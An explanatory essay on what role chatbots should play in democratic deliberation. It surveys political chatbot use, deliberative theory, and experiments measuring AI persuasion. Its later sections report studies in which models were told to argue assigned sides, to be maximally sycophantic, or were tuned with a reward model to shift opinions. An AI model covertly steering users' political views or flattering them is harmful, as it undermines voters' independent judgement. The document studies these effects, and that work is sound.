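# What civic role conversational AI should play in democratic deliberation

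## What do people ask chatbots about politics, and how could chatbots answer?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions on almost any subject, including politics. People ask them what a bill would do, whether a candidate really made a certain remark, and sometimes how to vote. Informed people disagree on many of these questions, often because their values differ. Newspapers, broadcasters and teachers have had generations to work out how to handle such questions, while AI companies have had only a few years. There is no settled view of what part chatbots should play in deliberation, the exchange of reasons among citizens about what they should decide together.

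### Six ways to answer one question

Two weeks before an election, a voter might ask an assistant which party's tax plan is better. One party would cut income tax at every level, and the other would raise the top rate to pay for childcare.

The assistant could *refuse and redirect*, declining to compare the parties and pointing the voter to their programmes or an official election site. It could *inform*, setting out only the tax rates in each plan, who would pay more or less, and what independent economists expect each plan to cost. Or it could *present the sides evenly* by also giving the best case for each plan (lower taxes leave people free to use what they earn; childcare lets more parents work), with equal depth and rigour.

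A *nudge* is harder to spot. It steers people by changing how information or a choice appears, without forbidding anything. An assistant nudges voters towards reflection if it asks what they want from a tax system before showing them either party's plan. It may be nudging them towards one party if it always shows that party's plan first.

An assistant *advocates* when it recommends one option over the others. It can argue for the childcare plan on its merits, or ask about the voter's priorities and recommend the party that fits them. An assistant *mediates* when it helps people who disagree look for something they can all accept. The voter and a sister with a different view on taxes could each explain their position, and the assistant could summarise both and look for a policy acceptable to them both. A town could try the same with several hundred residents.

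Real answers mix these roles, and the roles overlap. An informative answer can also steer readers, because it requires choosing which facts to include.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters in the US midterm elections who used AI to research their ballot and even to decide whom to vote for. Before a local school board election, David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked AI which candidate was the closest match, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compares this kind of request with a voting advice application, a tool that matches a voter's answers on policy statements with the parties' stated positions. The paper argues for taking chatbots seriously in this role because they are more likely to reach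 the voters who know least about politics.

### What shapes the answer

Which of the six responses the voter gets depends largely on how a company built and set up the assistant. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers tune those numbers on an enormous body of text until the program is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word. It produces sentences by repeating this prediction. At this stage the model has no fixed way of handling politics. Given the tax question, it might continue with a party leaflet, a newspaper column or an insult from a comment thread, since its training text contains all of them.

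Companies then train the model further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. If the guidelines for comparing answers favour balance on tax policy, the model will usually give balanced answers, whereas guidelines that favour caution will usually lead it to refuse. Further training can also make a model more persuasive. The University of Oxford (2025), summarising a *Science* paper with nearly 77,000 British participants, reported that fine-tuning, a form of further training, can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as huge proprietary ones.

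A quicker tool is the system prompt, text that the company, or another business building on its model, places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. It leaves the model's numbers unchanged, and anyone with access can rewrite it in minutes. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, printed two of their system prompts in full. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o in one to be as sycophantic as possible and to treat the user as an expert whose beliefs deserved respect, and in the other to persuade the user of a randomly chosen stance, using only accurate information and logical argument.

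Many assistants also search the web before they answer, so their answers partly depend on which pages they find. Katie Harbath points out in *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, published in her newsletter Anchor Change, that several large news organisations block AI companies from collecting their articles. This makes assistants more likely to draw on material published with AI search in mind, including by governments.

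### What a shift in points means

Much of the evidence on AI and political opinion comes from randomised experiments. Suppose researchers ask 2,000 people how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that the government should raise the top rate of income tax. They then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. One group discusses the tax with an assistant that argues for the increase, while the control group chats with it about gardening. Everyone then answers the question again. If the average answer is now 56 in the first group and 52 in the control group, the attitude shift is 4 points.

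Assigning people to the two groups at random makes the comparison fair. With enough people, the groups start out nearly alike in age, income, party and traits nobody measured, so a sizeable gap at the end most likely comes from the conversation. The control group also accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as people giving milder answers the second time they are asked. Small chance differences between the groups remain, so researchers give a range around the result, perhaps 2.5 to 5.5 points in this case.

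An average shift of 4 points could mean that everybody moved by 4 points, or that one person in ten moved by 40 and the rest did not move, so it does not mean that 4% of people changed their vote. Someone who goes from 20 to 24 still opposes the tax, while someone who goes from 48 to 52 now narrowly supports it but may vote on immigration instead, or not vote at all. Researchers also arrange the conversations in the experiment, and outside it many voters may never have one. If only 8% of an electorate did, and each of them moved by 4 points, average opinion in the electorate would move by about a third of a point. That could still matter in a close race, so some researchers ask about voting intention directly and return weeks later to see how much of the shift has lasted.

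In one of their trials, Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 people in the UK rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. Each person then researched two of the four topics, some with a chatbot and some with a search engine, and rated the statements again. Both groups learned about the same amount. Because the control group was searching the web, this finding means the chatbot did roughly as well as a search engine, not that chatbots have no effect.

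### How many people ask

Estimates of political use differ several-fold, and a good part of the spread comes from what each survey counted.

Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed 2,499 eligible UK voters in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. They found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot for politics. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body behind the research, gives the figure as one voter in eight. The paper's abstract says these people sought information relevant to their electoral choice in the week before the election. But the survey question was much broader, and respondents ticked a box if they had asked a chatbot for information or advice on UK current affairs or political issues, including the election, at any time in the previous four weeks. Someone who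 had asked only about the cost of living would have counted. When the same survey included chatbots in a list of news sources, only 9% chose them, compared with 54% for television. So 13% looks more like an upper bound on election use in 2024 than an estimate.

The most useful recent US figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, conducted from 12 to 18 October 2026, about three weeks before the midterms. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% said they were using chatbots for information related to those elections. A news report with the detailed results, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), puts the share at 15% of chatbot users, 11% of adults under 50 and 4% of older adults. Among people using chatbots this way, 76% wanted candidates' positions on issues,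 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is about 3% of all adults, a rough estimate because it is based on 427 respondents, with a margin of error of 5.7 points.

Harbath's own poll of US voters, run in spring 2026 with the Rainey Center, a policy organisation, covered a longer period. Nine per cent said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter. Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* puts the figure from the same poll at about one in five because it includes people who said they might do so in future. The poll's findings on purpose also come from this larger group, so they partly describe what people imagine doing: 44% named summaries of political news and 43% named fact-checks. CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder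 the Democratic Process?*, an article from a Washington think tank, instead presents the 9% as the share who planned to research the midterms with AI. The same article has more informative figures from Britain, where 9% had used chatbots for political information but only 4.5% had used them to help decide how to vote.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for political information are higher when pollsters ask about intentions or word the question broadly. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of registered US voters in a May 2026 Change Research poll planned to seek political information from chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. Yet 63% of the same sample were not comfortable using one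 to help choose a candidate in the midterms.

All of these surveys probably miss people who do not realise they are reading AI text. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Someone who looks up a candidate and reads the summary may well tell a pollster that they used a search engine.

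Records of actual conversations don't depend on users' memories. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used two language models to classify what users wrote in 4.3 million conversations from three public collections covering 2023 to 2025. Politics came up in 3.9% of the conversations, broadly defined to include complaints to public agencies and questions about benefits. Of the political messages, 64.7% sought information or explanation, most of the rest asked for help with writing or documents, and 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued a point. In the largest collection, elections and voting made up 4.8% of political conversations, or roughly one in 600 of all conversations. None of the collections is a representative sample of voters, and the political share was much higher, at 18.7%, in the one consisting of chats people chose to make public.

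Going by these records, the voter with the tax question is unusual. Most people who bring politics to an assistant want something explained or drafted, and someone who asks how a tax credit works mainly needs a correct answer. The choice among the six roles matters for a smaller set of messages.

### One default, millions of conversations

Chatbots may receive many political questions even if these are a small share of all messages. Zu cites OpenAI's figures for July 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users and received 18 billion messages a week. If one message in a thousand raised a contested political question, ChatGPT alone would have received 18 million such questions a week. Use is also concentrated. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Gemini, while roughly one in ten or fewer use Grok or Claude. A company with a widely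 used chatbot therefore affects all of its users at once when it chooses a default answer, meaning what the chatbot says when nobody has instructed it to take a side.

When a newspaper endorses a tax plan, supporters of a rival plan can read the editorial and reply. A chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen, usually as a single fluent text rather than the list of sources a search engine would have offered. A slight lean towards one party could recur in millions of these exchanges without any user being able to notice the pattern, because each user sees only their own conversations.

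A company also can't stay out of politics by having its assistant refuse to answer, because refusal is itself a default the company chooses. Refusal may do the most harm to voters who have few other places to ask. Harbath describes the companies' choice as one between refusing too much, which is paternalistic, and letting everything through, which risks influencing elections. Companies have written different rules for such cases. Whether those rules are good depends partly on what citizens need from one another, and from their sources of information, when they make decisions together.

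## What does democratic deliberation require of its participants?

Political theorists have worked on this question for decades, mostly without AI in mind. Deliberative democrats hold that citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons for the laws they support. In their view, a law is legitimate when people who voted against it still have good reason to accept it, and a vote alone does not give them that reason. If 51% of voters pass a childcare tax without explaining why, they have not justified it to the other 49%.

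### What the theorists ask for

Jürgen Habermas and John Rawls shaped most versions of this view. *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (Mouffe, 2000) summarises both thinkers before arguing against them. For Habermas, a decision is legitimate to the extent that people reached it through the better argument rather than through pressure or power. Seyla Benhabib, a follower of Habermas, turned this into rules of debate. Everyone has the same chance to speak, ask questions and open a discussion, and anyone may challenge the topic or the rules themselves. Nobody may exclude a person who can show that the proposal affects them. Habermas does not expect any real debate to meet this standard fully, but uses it to measure how close debates come.

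Rawls started from the fact that free people will go on disagreeing about religion, morality and philosophy. He concluded that state power is justifiable only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably endorse. Public reason is the kind of argument that fits this condition. For example, other citizens can at least weigh a voter's appeal to equal liberty, but only fellow believers can accept that the state should ban a rival faith because scripture condemns it.

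Joshua Cohen, who builds on Rawls, put discussion itself at the centre. *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (Cohen, 1989) describes a democratic association as one whose members justify the terms of their life together through public argument among equal citizens. A later essay by Cohen, which Mouffe quotes, places this reasoning "among equals who are governed by the decisions". The condition that participants be governed by the decisions matters a good deal for machines.

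Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson give the most practical account. *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the opening chapter of their 2004 book, argues that people must justify decisions with reasons that everyone who hears them can understand and that others seeking fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. The discussion must end in a decision that is binding for a time but open to later challenge. Their example is the US debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They consider it poor deliberation, but the Bush administration had publicly given the threat of weapons of mass destruction as a reason for war, so critics could later hold the government to it. *An Interview with Amy Gutmann* (2001) discusses three principles from the pair's earlier work: reciprocity, publicity and accountability. Reciprocity means that citizens owe one another the kind of justification they would want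 for themselves.

The four accounts differ in emphasis, but five requirements run through them:

- Reason-giving: participants support their proposals with reasons that others could accept, rather than with threats or rewards.
- Equal standing: everyone whom the decision will bind may speak, object and ask for an explanation.
- Sincerity: participants mean what they say and could change their minds. Gutmann and Thompson argue that a government that deceives people about its main reason for a war also fails to respect them.
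- Publicity: people give their reasons in the open and in terms that their audience can understand.
- Accountability: those who argue and decide must answer to the people who live with the result.

### Judging a part by what it does for the whole

Hardly any political conversation meets all five. An election leaflet leaves out the other side's case, and a cabinet meets in private. Jane Mansbridge and colleagues responded to this problem in a 2012 essay on deliberative systems, which Owen and Smith quote at length and criticise in *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn*. Mansbridge and colleagues argue that no single forum could deliberate well enough to legitimate most of what a democracy decides, so we should also judge the whole system, including parliaments, courts, media, schools, campaign groups and everyday talk. Some parts of it do work that others do less well. A good system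 brings relevant information and reasons to bear (its epistemic function), promotes mutual respect (its ethical function) and includes people (its democratic function). Something that looks bad in isolation may still help the system. For instance, fiercely partisan rhetoric can draw in people whom politics had ignored.

On this view, an assistant can be useful without deliberating. For example, it might explain a tax table to a voter who then argues about it with their sister. But it could harm the system, even if it answered every question well, if its answers led them to stop having that argument.

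Owen and Smith object that a system could pass this kind of test without any citizens deliberating at all. In a model by Robert Goodin that they discuss, politicians do the reasoning and citizens only vote. They also object to adding up deliberative quality across a whole society. John Dryzek, another systems theorist, judged that the rhetoric of the Australian populist Pauline Hanson had made the country more deliberative on balance, because it brought neglected positions into the open. Owen and Smith reply that this sacrifices the equal standing of the people whom Hanson's racist remarks targeted. They suggest, as one possible remedy, requiring every part of the system to show a minimum of respect, with exceptions for people fighting serious political inequality.

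Their point about distribution applies to chatbots. An assistant that sharpened the arguments of well-read users and did little for everyone else would raise the total but widen the gap. The hope behind *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* was that chatbots would reach the voters who know least. Whether they do depends on who uses them and how, so it can't be judged from the quality of a single answer.

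### Can an assistant be a partner?

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) propose in *Habermolt* that AI agents deliberate on behalf of human users, since limited time and attention restrict how many people can deliberate themselves. But Pressly (2026) argues in *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human* that an AI agent can never be an adequate partner in democratic deliberation. Pressly's paper is a workshop draft, so its details may change.

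Pressly begins with the best case, an imaginary assistant called Citibot that is publicly owned, open-source, free to everyone and at least as good at deliberating as a human being. These assumptions set aside concerns about factual errors, slant and corporate control. Pressly argues, for several reasons, that something essential would still be missing.

One requirement is reciprocity. Pressly argues that taking another person's reasons as seriously as one's own partly means recognising that one might have been in that person's place. The voter with the tax question could have been the neighbour who pays the top rate, but nobody could have been Citibot. Taken literally, this argument is too strong, because many philosophers think that nobody could have been born to different parents either, yet people still deliberate with their neighbours. Pressly's better point is that fellow citizens are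 vulnerable in similar ways, both to the state and to one another, whereas an assistant has no income to tax and no child who needs a nursery place. This point would weaken if AI systems one day had interests that a law could damage, but nobody has shown that today's assistants have any.

Pressly also points to an imbalance of power. Users summon Citibot, give it a topic and close the window when they have had enough, and Citibot cannot do the same to them. Pressly considers this closer to giving orders than to partnership. That describes the user and the software reasonably well, but it leaves out the company that sets a real assistant's default answer for all its users. Citibot, which exists only in a thought experiment, has no private owner. In practice, the company's power is probably the more serious threat to equal standing.

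The strongest premise is that an assistant is not accountable in the way citizens are. Tax law binds the voter and the sister, and the state can punish them if they break it. Nobody can punish an assistant, although its owner can alter or delete it. Pressly concludes that an assistant lacks the standing to demand reasons from citizens. This follows almost directly from Cohen's condition that the participants live under the decisions they make. Cristina Lafont, in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, likewise describes self-rule as an arrangement in which people make the law and are subject to it.

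A passage in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) adds a practical reason, which is that parties who can escape the consequences of a discussion are unlikely to accept the discipline of reasoning together. For example, a firm that can move its investment elsewhere at little cost has no need to reason with workers about labour standards. An AI assistant is even less exposed than such a firm, because none of the consequences of a discussion fall on it.

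Living under a law gives people a claim to a say in it and to an explanation of it, but they don't need to live under it to offer a reason worth hearing. A French economist who has never lived in Britain can publish a sound objection to a British tax plan, and British voters would be foolish to ignore it just because British law does not bind the economist.

Pressly's remaining premise is that citizens share a world and are stuck with one another in it. A passenger on a bus can't swipe away a stranger with irritating opinions. Even after getting off, the passenger knows that the stranger is still out there, talking to other people. The observation is a good one, but physical presence can't be what matters most, since citizens have long argued by letter, pamphlet and telephone. Pressly grants that a human in an online chatroom is present in the world in a way that an AI agent is not. The difference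 seems to be that the human is vulnerable to the same collective decisions as other participants, which brings the argument back to accountability.

So the main argument against AI partners is that they do not have to live with the decision. That argument is sound, and giving them more knowledge or fluency would not answer it. It also applies to Nicholas Croce's proposal, which Pressly discusses, to give AI agents seats in democratic assemblies. It applies less clearly to Low and colleagues' agents, because each one speaks for a person whom the decision does bind, much as a lawyer speaks for a client. Owen and Smith's objection fits these agents better, because they could exchange excellent arguments without any citizen having argued with another.

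### Would citizens lose the habit of arguing?

Pressly argues that even people who use an assistant only for practice or as an aid could become worse at deliberating. Just as typing on an old phone keypad feels slow to anyone used to a full keyboard, fellow citizens may come to seem slow and stubborn beside a patient, well-informed machine. People might then lose patience with one another, or lose confidence that ordinary citizens can govern themselves. They might also stop practising the judgement and attention that the machine supplies.

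The evidence is strongest for the loss of judgement. Pressly cites an MIT study in which students wrote essays using a language model, a search engine or no tools. Those with the model found the task easier but were less inclined to evaluate its output critically. Writing an essay differs from arguing with a neighbour, so Pressly has to assume that a similar effect would appear in deliberation. But writing an essay with a model resembles the drafting help that Zu found people already ask assistants for.

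The claim about tolerance has less evidence behind it. Few of the political messages in Zu's records argued a point, so chatbots do not yet seem to be replacing many human opponents. Pressly cites research showing that people are more likely to be rude to chatbots than to other people, but the claim that they will carry this rudeness into a council meeting is a prediction. Pressly also acknowledges contrary evidence that AI agents moderating discussions made participants more tolerant of opposing views. Pressly responds that the participants learned to tolerate views that a machine had expressed or reworded, but not necessarily the people who hold them. Researchers could test this by bringing the participants back a few weeks later to talk to an opponent without any AI.

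Pressly does not expect a catastrophe but argues for precaution because lost habits are hard to restore. That is reasonable advice for a government considering moving its public consultations onto a chatbot. It is less convincing for someone who can't follow the tax debate and has nobody to ask, because they may never get as far as arguing with anyone. The effect on users' practice in judging also depends on what the assistant does. They still have some judging to do if it explains why economists disagree about the cost of childcare, but get no practice if it gives them a finished opinion.

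### Helping without taking part

Many people and things support deliberation without taking part in it. A teacher can explain both tax plans without telling the class which one to prefer, a librarian can find the budget report for a reader whose politics the librarian may detest, and an encyclopedia can inform voters without having a vote. Pressly's argument about partnership is compatible with these roles. The systems view explains why they are valuable, since Mansbridge and colleagues count schools and the media among the parts of a deliberative system.

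Comparing assistants to teachers, librarians and encyclopedias makes assistants look a little better than they are. Teachers and librarians are citizens themselves, and they answer to an employer who can hear complaints. An expert who spots a mistake in an encyclopedia entry can get it corrected for all readers, because they all read the same text, whereas an assistant writes a new answer for each person.

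Gutmann and Thompson's conditions for relying on experts could also apply to AI assistants. Experts must explain the basis for their conclusions in ways citizens can understand. Citizens also need some independent ground for trust, such as a record of reliable judgements or checks by other experts. An assistant can partly meet the first condition by giving its sources and reasoning. It can't provide independent evidence of its own reliability, so the second condition depends on outsiders who test its answers across many conversations and publish the results.

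Of the six roles, Pressly's partnership argument does not apply to refusing, informing or presenting the sides evenly, because an assistant can do all three without posing as a fellow citizen. It can also mediate, since a mediator is not a party to the dispute. The worry about lost habits is a reason to design these roles carefully rather than forbid them. Nudging does not involve a claim to partnership either, but a hidden nudge fails the publicity requirement even when its purpose is good.

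Pressly's argument excludes one form of advocacy, in which the assistant urges the childcare plan on the voter as though it had a citizen's stake in the result. The assistant would then be claiming a standing it does not have. Its sincerity would also be in doubt, since the model that Luettgau and colleagues told to argue a randomly chosen stance would have argued the reverse on a different draw. A voter who instead asks for the strongest case for the plan can adopt that case, reject it or try it out on the sister, and remains the one who argues. A recommendation based on the voter's own priorities is harder to classify. The stake is the voter's, but the assistant weighs the priorities, so much depends on whether the voter can follow and dispute how it weighed them.

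### Critics who want the politics back

Some critics think that requirements like these suit a seminar better than a democracy. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han make this complaint about research on AI and democracy. They argue that much of it assumes individuals will set aside their interests and reason their way to the common good, often in minipublics, small groups of randomly selected citizens. They see this as an attempt to have democracy without politics or the struggle for power. In their own account, people take part in politics as members of parties, movements and associations, and the losers of an election accept defeat because they have a chance of winning later.

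One of Farrell and Han's examples is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota that includes Muslim centres, churches, childcare workers and white rural residents. When the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, ending the constitutional right to abortion, the group's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition and some of its rural members supported the ruling. The group stayed together, and the following year it was a core part of the coalition behind a large package of social legislation, which passed with a majority of one in the state senate. Farrell and Han credit years of practice at negotiating shared interests. The group's organisers, for example, met for four hours every other Monday.

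Farrell and Han would probably care more about how assistants affect groups like this than about the quality of one answer to one voter. An assistant asked about the tax plans could say which unions, employers and parents' groups support each one, what they stand to gain and how to join them. Farrell and Han ask, but do not settle, whether AI might sometimes be more useful if it were visibly biased towards one perspective. They are wary of campaigns that use AI to tailor a separate appeal to each small group of voters, because voters gathered in this way have few ties to one another. Reasons still matter, because what the organisers did on those Mondays was itself a kind of deliberation among people who had brought their interests with them.

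Mouffe disagrees with the deliberative democrats more fundamentally, arguing that some conflicts between values have no rational solution and that every consensus excludes somebody. In Mouffe's view, democratic politics should turn enemies into adversaries, people whose ideas we fight but whose right to defend them we accept. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean in practice, and changing sides is more like a conversion than losing an argument. Mouffe calls this model agonistic pluralism, after the Greek word for a contest. Mouffe argues that when politics offers too little open confrontation, people lose interest in it or put their passions into conflicts that democratic institutions can't manage.

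For the tax question, Mouffe would presumably want an answer that makes the conflict clear. One plan gives more weight to the freedom to keep what one earns, the other to equality between families, and an assistant that ended with a sensible-sounding compromise would obscure that choice. Mouffe has argued that purely neutral procedures cannot exist, so she would have reason to distrust AI mediation, and even more reason to distrust a company that calls its default answer neutral. But this doesn't justify an assistant that campaigns. Mouffe wants several positions to compete openly, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users that promoted one of them would make the contest less equal.

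The criticism applies more strongly to Habermas than to Gutmann and Thompson, who do not expect most deliberation to end in agreement. They ask citizens to choose justifications that minimise their differences with their opponents, so that they can still cooperate on other things. Mouffe's warning applies even to this modest request, because an assistant that always looks for the mildest wording may make a group's real grievance sound like a misunderstanding.

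## How far can a chatbot change political opinions when told to?

A chatbot that campaigned for one party would make the contest less equal only if it changed people's minds. Since late 2025, several large experiments have measured how much chatbots do this. In all of them, researchers told the model which side to argue for, so the results describe chatbots acting as advocates and don't show what happens when a voter simply asks about a tax plan.

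### Elections in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots around three national elections and one state ballot. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that used those answers and, where necessary, a web search to argue for one of the candidates. The conversations took about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

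Afterwards, people who had talked to the pro-Trump model were on average 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris one. People who opposed the model's candidate moved most. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris model, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump one. People who already agreed with the model changed their preference only slightly, but they became more likely to say they would vote. For both candidates' supporters, the stated likelihood of voting was about two points higher after talking to a model that supported their candidate than after talking to one that supported the opponent.

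The gaps were much larger in 2025 in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118). In the standard version of the experiment, Canadians who talked to a model favouring Pierre Poilievre ended up 10.0 points closer to Poilievre than those whose model favoured Mark Carney. In Poland, where the candidates were Karol Nawrocki and Rafał Trzaskowski, the equivalent gap was 9.9 points. Each gap is between two groups that the models moved in opposite directions, so if both models shifted their groups equally, each shift was about five points. Canadians' stated votes are consistent with this, since the share choosing Carney rose by 5 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Carney model. Smithsonian Magazine therefore overstates what any one chatbot did when it describes these results as chatbots shifting ratings by ten points.

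Only the Massachusetts experiment, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, gave some participants a control conversation. Strong opponents who talked to a model that supported the measure ended up 14.8 points more favourable to it than strong opponents in the control group. Strong supporters who talked to a model that opposed it moved 5.6 points the other way. The 14.8-point estimate comes from only 99 people, and the true effect could be as small as 6 points or as large as 24.

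One likely reason for the differences is how much people already knew. By late 2024 few Americans had much left to learn about Trump, whereas many people in Massachusetts had probably never thought hard about psychedelics. Earlier research on campaigns also found that voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. If this explanation is right, chatbots would have the most influence in little-known contests, such as the school board election for which David Rand, who co-wrote the paper, consulted AI.

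For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, but that figure comes from separate studies with different participants. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares chatbots with political advertising in a single US experiment. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people who supported lower, in-state college fees for immigrants without legal status by 13.5 percentage points, compared with an unrelated video. Conversations with chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. These figures are changes in the share of people who support a policy, so they can't be compared directly with Lin and colleagues' points on a 0–100 scale. The chatbots had a larger effect, but they also took more of each person's time.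 A chatbot typically wrote about 600 words in a conversation, and the video may well have been more persuasive per minute.

### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* paper that the University of Oxford summarised, is the largest of these studies. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political statements, for nine minutes on average. Their attitudes shifted by an average of 9.4 points across the conditions tested.

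Much of that effect doesn't require a conversation. People who read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shifted by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model added 3.6. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller US study, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a small study can easily miss a gain of three or four points.

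Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training was associated with an extra 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of the further training OpenAI had given them. That difference is larger than the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power, and they could not see what OpenAI had changed.

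Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to be persuasive. Teaching them to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made almost no difference. Adding a reward model worked better. This second model was trained on tens of thousands of conversations to predict how far a reply would move the other person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted several replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. For openly available models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. It took one small model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. The leading companies' own models gained only about 0.6 points. A campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without those companies' permission, and their usage rules could not stop it.

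Personalisation had surprisingly little effect, given how much people have worried about it since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Giving the model information about the person, such as age, party and reasons for their view, moved opinion by an extra 0.4 points on average, and never by more than one. In Poland, Lin and colleagues tested a version without personalisation, and the gap between the candidates narrowed by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the best model, instructions, training and personalisation would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who started out opposed.

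Models from different companies also vary in how much they change opinions. In a second experiment with 6,157 Americans, in November 2025, Chen and colleagues told each model to argue against the participant's existing view on immigration or the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of people supporting the policy by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error on these averages are wide, though Claude's lead over Grok was clear on the minimum wage alone. All four companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may be out of date. The models almost always did as the researchers asked, which may matter more for the companies' rules than the ranking does. Claude declined to argue one side and discussed both in one conversation, the only such case in the experiment.

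### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders on ten UK policy questions. Everyone communicated by typing, and the researchers did not tell recipients whether the persuader was human.

| Human persuaders | Attitude shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
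|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job. For the coaching, 43 debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their one-point improvement was small enough to be chance. The researchers also estimated each person's effect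 separately and found nobody who reliably beat the AI's average.

When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Normally it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Conversations still ran for about as many turns as before, so the number of turns doesn't explain the AI's usual advantage.

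Most of the AI's advantage over experts seems to come from how much it can write, which limits how widely the result applies. Nobody can deliver 294 words in a second on a doorstep, and we can't tell from the experiment how an AI would do there. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting to stop people using AI-written text, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans down. A canvasser with prepared answers might have narrowed the gap. But AI assistants work in written chat, where the advantage is greatest, and companies have little reason to slow them down.

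### Do facts do the persuading?

The AI's messages consisted mostly of factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

The 2025 studies also found that chatbots were more persuasive when they used facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight instructions. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the other person's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique campaigners have used to change minds on the doorstep. When Lin and colleagues forbade their models to use facts, the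 gap between the candidates shrank from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland.

Chen and colleagues, however, used the same information instructions as the *Science* study and found no overall benefit. The instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. People shifted more in conversations where the chatbot suggested something concrete to do, such as calling a state representative, but not in those where it cited more sources and numbers. The chatbot may suggest an action only once the person is already starting to agree, though. Chen and colleagues also question the Canadian and Polish comparison, since forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation.

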